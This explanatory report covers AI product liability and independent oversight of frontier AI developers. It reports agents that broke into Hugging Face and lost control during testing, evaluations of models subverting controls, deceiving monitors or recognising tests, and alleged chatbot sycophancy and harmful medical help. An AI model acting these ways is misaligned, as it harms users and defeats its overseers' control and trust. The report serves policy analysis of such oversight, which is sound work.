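Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Applying the test doesn't require understanding how an AI model works. But California's Supreme Court has limited it to cases where everyday experience gives people a clear expectation. Most people expect a parked car not to explode, but they have no settled view on how many septic patients a hospital's software should identify.

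The other test weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. Many states also require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The family might propose an alert threshold of 0.5. With invented figures for a hospital where 200 patients deteriorate each year:

| Threshold | Deteriorating patients caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 160 | 800 |
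| 0.5 | 170 | 2,500 |

The proposed threshold would produce 170 more false alerts for each extra patient caught, or about 28 hours of nursing at ten minutes per alert. A jury could reasonably decide either way, because that seems a reasonable amount of work to save a life, but nurses who get three times as many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones. The new threshold also would not have helped this patient, whose score peaked below it, at 0.35.

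California law is more favorable to claimants on this point. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden to the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Where opacity hurts a claimant

If a family sues over a hospital's AI model, no expert can read the code and point to the mistake, as one could with ordinary software. Courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself. In 2013 a federal judge allowed a claim that a Toyota had accelerated on its own to go to trial, although the claimant's experts could not identify the software fault. That inference works less well for a model whose maker has disclosed that it will miss one deteriorating patient in five than for a car, which should never accelerate on its own.

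A better approach is to describe the flaw by its results. If the maker's test records show that the model caught only 18 of 40 patients on beta blockers, which slow the heart, and this patient was taking one, the family can identify the flaw without explaining the model's parameters. Their expert can also raise the pulse in the patient's record to what it might have been without the drug, run the model again and see whether the score passes 0.6.

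An alternative design is easiest to find outside the model. Retraining the model would be expensive, and the new version might miss patients the old one caught. A rule that sounds an alert whenever the breathing rate passes 30 a minute costs almost nothing, and the expert can run the patient's record through it in seconds to see whether it would have sounded an alert. A claimant who proposes a different fuel tank may need several crash tests to show that it would have prevented the harm.

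The family must also prove that an alert would have saved the patient. Suppose nurses act on 80% of alerts in time, and prompt treatment saves 60% of the patients who would otherwise die. The probability that an alert would have saved this patient is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. American claimants generally have to show that causation is more likely than not, so the family narrowly loses. (Some states compensate for a lost chance of survival, but mainly in malpractice cases.) The family would face the same difficulty with an alarm that used hand-written rules, so opacity is not the cause.

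Opacity therefore hurts claimants less than it first appears, provided they can get the test records, logs and a working copy of the model. Without these, the family's only evidence is one unexplained death and a published error rate.

### Software as a product in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive originally covered only products placed on the market after that date, and the old one covered only those placed before it, so neither would have covered a product placed on the market that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

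The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the text sent to the legislators for signature, counts software as a product. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's articles, this includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software falls outside the rules if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

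Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. If a software agent deletes a person's family photographs and there is no backup, that person can claim for the loss, but a company cannot claim for a deleted customer database. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not covered either, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model has to rely on other law.

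The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. The European Court of Justice drew the same line in 2021, when it held that bad advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gives the same advice is harder to classify, because it is software but the harm comes from following its advice. The directive seems best read as covering the chatbot, which generates the mistake itself rather than printing a columnist's, but a court will have to settle this.

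### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts judge expectations by what the public at large may expect, regardless of the particular patient's hopes. They must consider all the circumstances, and three of those the article lists bear directly on learned models.

The first is any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for what its model learns in service.

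Courts assessing defect also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including inattentive use. People predictably come to rely on automated advice, so the hospital software's maker would struggle to argue that the nurse's reliance was unforeseeable.

The factor that helps the family most is that, when a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and software meant to warn of a patient's deterioration is similar. But a single failure can't be conclusive, because then every warning system that ever missed anything would be defective, including ones that save hundreds of lives. Courts will have to decide what detection rate the public may expect, and for which patients.

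### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. The maker may have to compile information it already holds into new documents, so the family could ask for the results for patients on beta blockers even if nobody had tabulated them.

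This can't produce an explanation that does not exist, because the duty covers only evidence at the maker's disposal. Article 10 deals with what remains unexplained. The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the court presumes a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
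- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use

A breach of the AI Act, such as failing to keep a log the law requires, can trigger the second presumption, although most of the relevant duties don't yet apply. The third presumption will seldom help against a learned model, because an output such as a score of 0.35 doesn't look obviously faulty, unlike the exploding glass bottle that the recitals give as an example.

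Two other presumptions are more useful. If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever they can't fully prove is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity and give the example of a claimant who would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system", though the claimant does not have to show what makes those workings hard to explain.

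The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by arguing that the patient would probably have died anyway. In an American court, the 48% figure falls short because the family has to get past 50%. But under the directive the maker has to disprove the link, and a 52% chance that the patient would have died anyway may not be enough, especially in countries whose courts demand something close to certainty.

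These rules fit opaque models well because the claimant must still provide evidence about performance, but the maker bears the risk of whatever remains unexplained. If the family knew only that the model catches 80% of deteriorating patients and missed this one, a defect would be possible but hardly "likely". The figure of 18 in 40 makes a defect likely, so the case depends largely on whether the maker tested such patients and kept the results. A maker that never tested them has nothing to disclose. This gives makers a reason not to test, which regulators can correct by requiring subgroup tests before sale.

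### Control after sale and the state of knowledge

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. That defence isn't available if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, which for most AI products means until it abandons them.

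The maker could therefore be liable for drift. If the hospital changes its blood-test equipment and the model slowly gets worse, the family can argue that the maker should have supplied an update. The maker can reply that the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, and that the directive creates no duty to provide updates. The family probably has the better argument, because the wording of Article 11 isn't limited to security.

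The same rules determine who pays when a supplier's overnight update to a language model makes a medical app dangerous. If the app's maker agreed to the supply of the model, the model is a component within the maker's control, and both companies are liable for a defect in it. The patient can claim the whole sum from either company, and the two can then dispute their shares.

A maker can also defend itself by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what this maker knew. A model's opacity does not establish the defence by itself, because a defect can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it. A test on 40 patients taking beta blockers, for example, was enough to reveal the hospital model's weakness. The defence also has to hold for as long as the maker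 controls the product, so it weakens once somebody publishes the problem. It would fit best where no available test could have exposed the failure, which might describe some behaviour of large language models.

Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular products if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

### National laws and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

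Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found the states at "markedly different stages" in mid-2026. Hungary had already adopted its law in December 2025. The same overview reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, wants the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions in Article 10. The request is reasonable because the directive defines neither "likely" nor "excessive difficulties".

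If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the injured person may have a claim against the state.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which covered fault-based claims, such as a claim that the hospital had used the software carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The family can still sue the hospital under ordinary national negligence law, but without any AI-specific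 rules to help them prove their claim.

### Who pays when a person also made a mistake

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the American case that best shows how a jury divides blame. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he admitted fault.

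In August 2025 a federal jury found that Autopilot's design and warnings were defective. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which made Tesla liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

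The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had encouraged too much trust in the system. They did not have to explain its neural networks. Disclosure of the crash data mattered more. Tesla had said that it could not find important data from the crash, but a specialist working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding it.

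Under Article 13 of the European directive, a maker's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. Suppose the damages in the hospital case are 1 million and a court considers the nurse's inaction twice as blameworthy as the software. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker would owe about 330,000. Under the directive, it could owe the full million and would then have to recover the hospital's share, if national law allowed. Only fault by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, could reduce the sum.

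The European rule gives makers a much stronger reason to check that overseers can do what the manual expects of them. It can seem unfair to a maker whose software was only slightly to blame, but the hospital can usually pay its part, and it is better for two companies to dispute their shares of the compensation than for a family to receive too little.

### Chatbots in the American courts

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its role-playing chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that its service was not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the strict liability claims proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within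 the app". According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the judge also let claims proceed against Google as an upstream supplier.

No higher court will review that ruling soon, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The ruling remains an early decision by one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

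A language model app is hard to separate from its ideas because the text is what the product makes. Claimants therefore challenge features that the company chose. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT failed the consumer-expectations test. They also propose an alternative design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the family does not need to explain what happened inside the model. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that the teenager misused the product.

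In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, but the Raines had opposed it. The lawyers who requested it listed features they consider defective, including memory of intimate details, imitation of human empathy and excessive agreement with users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October that should join the group. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December.

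Another new suit is closer to medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that a woman cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, allegedly with ChatGPT's help, and later died. No court has tested the allegation. Product liability takes foreseeable use into account. A chatbot's maker can avoid FDA regulation by claiming no medical purpose, but it can hardly say that it did not foresee questions about medicines. Product liability therefore applies to general-purpose models that fall outside the duty to state an intended use.

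### California's suit and new legislation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but not under product liability law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on its law against unfair business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give investigators the details. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from that conduct. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

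The state doesn't have to find an injured customer or prove a design defect, and it can ask for changes before anybody is hurt. The suit is therefore closer to regulation than to a claim for damages. The court has not ruled on any of this yet. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, mostly over the company's claims that its products were safe, and Iowa included a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

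Legislators have been slower. In the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal liability claim. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish model cards and specifications. Neither bill seems to have become law. California has passed a law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This prevents the worst way a maker could exploit opacity, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

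### Warnings to an expert

In the United States, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Lawyers call this the learned-intermediary rule. It makes sense because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh side effects against benefits.

The rule depends on the expert being able to act on the warning. A nurse who is warned that "this model catches fewer than half of deteriorating patients on beta blockers" can check those patients by hand, but one who is warned only that "this model may miss some patients" can't tell which ones to check. The maker of an opaque model can give a warning as specific as the first only about groups it has tested, so the rule carries over to learned models only for those groups.

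The rule also might not cover the hospital's software. Courts developed it for doctors who prescribe a treatment, but a hospital's managers buy the software and a nurse works with it. A court might apply a related rule about sophisticated users, which depends on whether the maker could reasonably trust the hospital to pass the warning on. If a chatbot talks directly to patients, there is no expert between the maker and the patient.

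Even a good warning does not excuse a bad design. Many American courts expect a maker to remove a danger if it reasonably can, not just describe it. European law is stricter. Under the recitals of the EU Product Liability Directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Telling users to verify every output would therefore protect a maker very little in Europe, which is right because many users can't do it.

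### When certification protects the maker

In 1996 the balloon on a Medtronic catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel sued under New York law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against him 8–1. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review process, and Congress had barred states from adding safety requirements to federal ones for medical devices. A jury's finding that the design was defective would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

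A device maker's protection from state claims depends on how the device reached the market. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused that protection for a device cleared through 510(k), because that review compares a device with an older one and does not judge its safety directly. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and about 20 on a 510(k). Most AI devices use 510(k), so their makers remain open to state claims. It is less settled whether the protection covers De Novo devices, such as the IDx-DR eye-screening system. Aircraft makers have no general protection either, as a federal appeals court held in 2016 that an FAA type certificate does not by itself block state claims about design.

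European law gives a certified maker much less protection. Under Article 11, a maker whose product has passed a review is still liable for a defect unless complying with legal requirements caused it, meaning that the requirements themselves made the product dangerous.

For opaque models, the European rule is safer. The argument for *Riegel* is that expert regulators have already weighed a device's risks and benefits for all patients, while a jury sees only the patient who was hurt. That argument is sound if the regulator could identify the risks. When neither the maker nor the FDA can say what a model has learned, approval shows that it did well on the patients in the trial. Under *Riegel*, a patient unlike them would lose the right to sue based on evidence that never covered their case.

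### Whether liability can stand in for certification

Some people would rather let makers sell what they like and pay for any harm their products cause. This approach is attractive for learned models because a court can count injuries without understanding the model's parameters, and the maker, who knows most about the product, decides which precautions are worth their cost. Officials also don't have to write tests for a technology that changes every few months.

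But the threat of liability works only if the harm leads to a claim. A patient the hospital software fails to flag may never learn that software was involved, and an error that causes 100,000 people an hour's worry each doesn't harm any of them enough to justify a lawsuit. The threat also works slowly. The *Benavides* verdict came six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its software many times by then. When companies settle on secret terms, as in *Garcia*, other makers learn little about what went wrong.

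Boeing is a stronger counterexample to the idea. It was rich, was certain to be liable for any crash its software caused, and had faced many lawsuits over accidents, yet it still relied on one sensor.

The limit on what a defendant can pay matters most for disasters. Suppose a company worth 50 million runs a 1% risk of causing 5 billion in damage. The expected harm is 50 million, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of 50 million, or 500,000. A safeguard that removed the risk for 1 million would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company twice its expected loss. The directive forbids national ceilings on liability, but that doesn't help when the company can't pay the damages.

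Liability works best where mistakes are moderately harmful, somebody notices them and the maker can pay, which describes the wrist X-ray product fairly well. It is a poor replacement for certification where one failure could kill hundreds of people. Compulsory insurance could help, as it does for cars. But car insurers set their prices from millions of past accidents, and nobody has such a record for a new AI model. Before an insurer could price the risk of a disaster, somebody would have to examine the model and estimate how likely it was to cause one.

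## Independent assessment of general-purpose models

An assessor who examines a product on the public's behalf must be able to see the evidence, understand it and refuse approval. If they cannot see the evidence, they have to trust the maker's summary. If they cannot understand it, they can only check that the file is complete, and if they cannot refuse approval, they can only give advice.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two makers of the most capable general-purpose models, let outside assessors into their offices in late 2026. The assessors can see a good deal and understand part of it, but they have no authority to refuse anything.

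### Delegation in aviation

The FAA can demand an aircraft maker's evidence, employs engineers who can understand it, and can withhold the type certificate. But it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to a unit with this authority, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff.

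Delegation is sensible for routine findings, because the people who know a wing best usually work for the company that designed it, but it is risky for anything new. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated about a third of the certification plans early in the project and nearly nine in ten by late 2016. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, to assess it independently. The House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure.

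A separate committee appointed by the US transport secretary found the delegation system sound and recommended improving it. Congress largely agreed, and since 2020 the law has required the FAA to approve new members of these units individually and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on a critical system.

### Notified bodies

A European device maker chooses and pays its notified body. The notified body can inspect the maker's files and factory and can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but it also has a commercial reason to keep its clients happy.

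An independent assessor can miss evidence that a manufacturer hides. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a valid certificate. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed PIP, announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone before each one. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. EU rules now require notified bodies to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Manufacturers must also tell a new notified body about any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

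Both systems allow a conflict of interest because a public authority oversees the assessor. The FAA can take back a delegated finding, and a national authority can cancel a notified body's designation.

### What assessors can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

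METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

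| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Six staff for four months; can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour | First phase covers one training run |
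| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, but both may tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Still, the terms have improved. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*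 (2025), assessors a year earlier needed the company's written approval to publish anything.

Under these arrangements, assessors need the AI companies' permission to inspect, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) points out that the companies also choose who assesses them. Secrecy alone is not a good objection, because the public can't read Boeing's certification files either. It can still accept the FAA's conclusions because the FAA can inspect without Boeing's permission.

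*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that comparable ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. This criticism is fair but hard to act on while so few people know how to evaluate these models. Gyges's other criticism, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, is more serious because changing METR's staff would not fix it.

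### Tests without a pass mark

Assessors of general-purpose models have no preset pass mark like the one in the eye-screening trial described earlier, where the device had to find 85% of diseased patients.

One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that strong tests do not get models to subvert their controls. Suppose Apollo runs 10,000 independent tests and finds no subversion. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate in such situations is probably below 3 in 10,000. If OpenAI runs the model ten million times a day in similar situations, that still allows up to 3,000 attempts a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the attempts could achieve and how many the monitors would stop, and no standard sets a limit for either. The estimate also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

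Assessors can look at much the same evidence as the developer and reach a different conclusion, and nobody has the job of settling the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

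Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thinks talk of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

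An assessor can still draw useful conclusions without a pass mark. Finding that a model deceives its monitors is strong evidence against the developer's claim. An assessor can also show that an argument doesn't support its conclusion.

### Who can stop a release

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. OpenAI's protocols cover scope, security, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI decides whether to grant more access. At Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions, but the company can release the model regardless of them.

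Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority. A bank supervisor represents a government agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas an AI developer can turn the assessor away. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), although the institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

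Publicity gives assessors some influence. NPR reports that METR's November findings on Anthropic led to calls for new regulation. But it works slowly, and only on a company that cares about public opinion.

### Legal duties

The law requires a good deal of disclosure from these developers but almost no outside approval.

| Measure | Outside assessment | Power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
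|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | None | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
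| White House accord | External auditor by 31 December 2026 | None | Voluntary |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for makers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Makers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

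The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model around the time of release. They also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office does not approve the report. If it has serious concerns, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can then order the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the only one of the four measures that includes a real power to refuse a model, and that power applies after release.

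SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Both laws use a threshold based on training operations, so a developer that trains a dangerous model more efficiently could fall outside them.

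Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump's AI task force set deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

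Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start before the minimum standards exist, so it is unclear what they would audit against. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. That would be a change of direction, since the vice president had presented the accord as an alternative to regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

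### Safety cases

Other industries have used safety cases to approve systems for which no detailed standard existed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The operator must make this argument, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

British nuclear regulators developed the safety case approach after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. It spread offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry found that following detailed rules had not made operators think about their own hazards, and from 1992 each installation needed a safety case that the regulator had accepted. Railways adopted the approach in 1994, as privatisation split the network among many companies.

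AI developers like safety cases because they don't depend on a standard test. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Developers can't argue that a general-purpose model is safe for its intended use, so they usually argue instead that one particular catastrophe is unlikely.

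Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contains an argument of this kind, which METR (2026) reviewed in May. In simplified form:

1. **Claim:** the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development is very low.
2. **Argument:** such a catastrophe would require a model that can automate research in some field, and this model can't.
3. **Evidence:** a survey of how Anthropic's own staff use the model.

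The weakest step is the inference from the survey to the claim that the model can't automate research. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Step 2 also has a gap, because a model could dangerously speed up research before it could automate all of it.

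METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. But some of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. An offshore regulator that found a safety case inadequate could have kept the platform shut until the operator produced an adequate one.

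### The Nimrod inquiry

The best-known criticism of safety cases arose from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared by BAE Systems, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported its acceptance.

Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that the safety case should have found the danger but was full of errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since argued that the format encourages this, because engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't.

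Defenders of safety cases reply that any method of assurance can become paperwork, and that a written argument at least helps critics find weaknesses. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Some engineers now list reasons why each claim might be false and must answer each one.

METR's review supports the defenders, since it found a miscounted answer that would have gone unnoticed in a vaguer report. But having an independent reviewer was not enough for the Nimrod. A safety case needs a critic whose job is to find faults and who loses nothing by finding them. An assessor of AI systems who depends on the developer for future access risks losing that access.

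### An FDA for AI

Some people want a public agency to approve the most capable models before release, as the FDA approves new drugs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency.

The thalidomide case shows how the power to withhold approval can protect the public. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects when she first refused approval, but she could refuse because the company hadn't shown the drug to be safe.

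That makes the comparison attractive for opaque models. A regulator with Kelsey's power wouldn't have to explain a model or prove it dangerous, because the burden of proof would be on the developer. Requiring approval before release would also address the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for, which the threat of liability does little to deter.

The main objection is that drug approval needs a defined use and an accepted endpoint. A company tests a heart drug on patients with a certain condition and counts deaths and heart attacks. A general-purpose model has no defined use or accepted endpoint, so the agency would either approve models because their documents were impressive or refuse them all. Approval could also protect large companies from smaller competitors and delay useful models, including ones that find software flaws before attackers do.

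Assessment at release may also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a research prototype during OpenAI's internal tests, so an agency that examined only products ready for release would not have examined the prototype before the break-in.

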